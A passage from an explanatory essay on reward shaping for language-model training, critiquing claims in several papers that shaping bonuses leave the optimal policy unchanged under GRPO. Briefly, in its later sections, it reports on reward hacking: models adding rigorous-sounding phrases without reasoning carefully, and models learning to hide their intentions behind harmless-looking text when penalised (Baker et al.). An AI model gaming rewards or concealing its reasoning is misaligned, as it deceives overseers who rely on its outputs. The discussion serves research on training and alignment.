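| A | 1 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.875 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.275 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.225 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.925 |

The fourth column is the same as without shaping. In the last column, the model learns to prefer A to B, although both are correct.

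Crediting each token only with the rewards that follow it would make little difference. If the final score is zero, the shaping could make training more or less noisy, but it wouldn't change the average direction of training.

This derivation makes it possible to test a claim in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They trained a "thinking reward model" on about 103,000 pairs of reasoning texts that all reached correct answers, so that it would judge the quality of the reasoning separately from the result. The reward for a response is

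R = V × (1 − α + αq)

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the quality score between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

This doesn't preserve the set of best policies under V alone, although Zhang and colleagues state that it does. Two correct responses with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally good under V, but they earn 0.98 and 0.82 under the new reward. Their proof adds up the changes in a state score and keeps the score of the finished response, so the quality bonus remains. The state score also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the text so far doesn't determine.

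If the model can answer every question correctly, its best policy under the new reward still does so. Otherwise, a larger bonus may outweigh lower accuracy. A policy that is right 95% of the time with a quality score of 0.1 gets an average reward of 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78, while one that is right 85% of the time with a quality score of 0.9 gets 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.83.

GRPO can also give the bonus more influence than its weight suggests. In a group of two correct responses that earn 0.98 and 0.82, dividing by the standard deviation gives A values of 1 and −1, the same as in a group with one right and one wrong answer.

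Across three models, the bonus raised average scores on science and maths benchmarks by about 2 to 4 percentage points compared with rewarding the checked answer alone. This gain depended on the bonus changing the objective, since a truly policy-invariant version would have cancelled out. The quality score probably also helped because it contained information that the checked answer didn't. When Gao and colleagues added a learned estimate of whether the whole answer was correct, accuracy stayed at 30.6%, because the checked answer already supplied that information.

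Chu's main method raises the same problem. Before the main training begins, a small network learns a shaping score from preferred and rejected responses on 64 kinds of task. The total reward is the usual reward model's score plus 0.3 times the shaping score. With GRPO, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on MATH rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. These figures are averages over three runs with a single base model.

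Chu argues that the added score leaves the best policy unchanged because it depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished response, which depends on what the model writes, and the proof doesn't require its score to be zero. If the final score were zero, the shaping would have cancelled in GRPO and could not have produced these gains. The network seems to act as a second reward model, trained on a wider range of tasks. That may well be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a bad score would leave the best policy unchanged.

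*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards a model when using a tool turns a wrong provisional answer into a right one. The paper notes that this reward is a change in state score, but it doesn't claim that the whole system is policy-invariant, partly because GRPO applies the reward to groups of complete responses.

### Numbers or words

In their survey, Yang and colleagues warn that every shaping term gives the model "a new surface" to exploit. For example, rewards for careful reasoning can teach a model to insert phrases that sound rigorous without reasoning carefully. A reward for the final answer alone is harder to exploit because it depends on fewer things. The survey also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for undesirable reasoning taught models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text.

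Instead of using shaping rewards, a teacher can explain a principle to a language model in words, which isn't possible with a grid-world agent. The rubrics in *Health-SCORE* can be used either as a reward during training or as text in the prompt. Text in a prompt is easy to change, but models don't always follow it, as the tests of "Please do not cheat" showed.

Developers can also use words in the training itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of older Claude models, examined which kinds of training carry over to new situations. When a model was trained on cases similar to a test of misbehaviour, it did better on that test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. The model almost stopped misbehaving in the test's fictional dilemmas, even though it had to act in them rather than give advice. Training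 on texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

A shaping reward is similar to the narrow training in that study, because the model learns which responses score well in training situations but not why. Explanations of a principle may therefore generalise better to situations that nobody scored. But the study didn't compare explanations with shaping rewards, so this is only a plausible reading of its results.

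Instructions in words also leave more to the model's judgement than numerical rewards do. Mu and colleagues chose detailed rules partly because a general instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" does not specify what counts as harmful. For a requirement that a program can check, such as putting the answer in a box, a numerical reward is simpler and leaves less room for interpretation.
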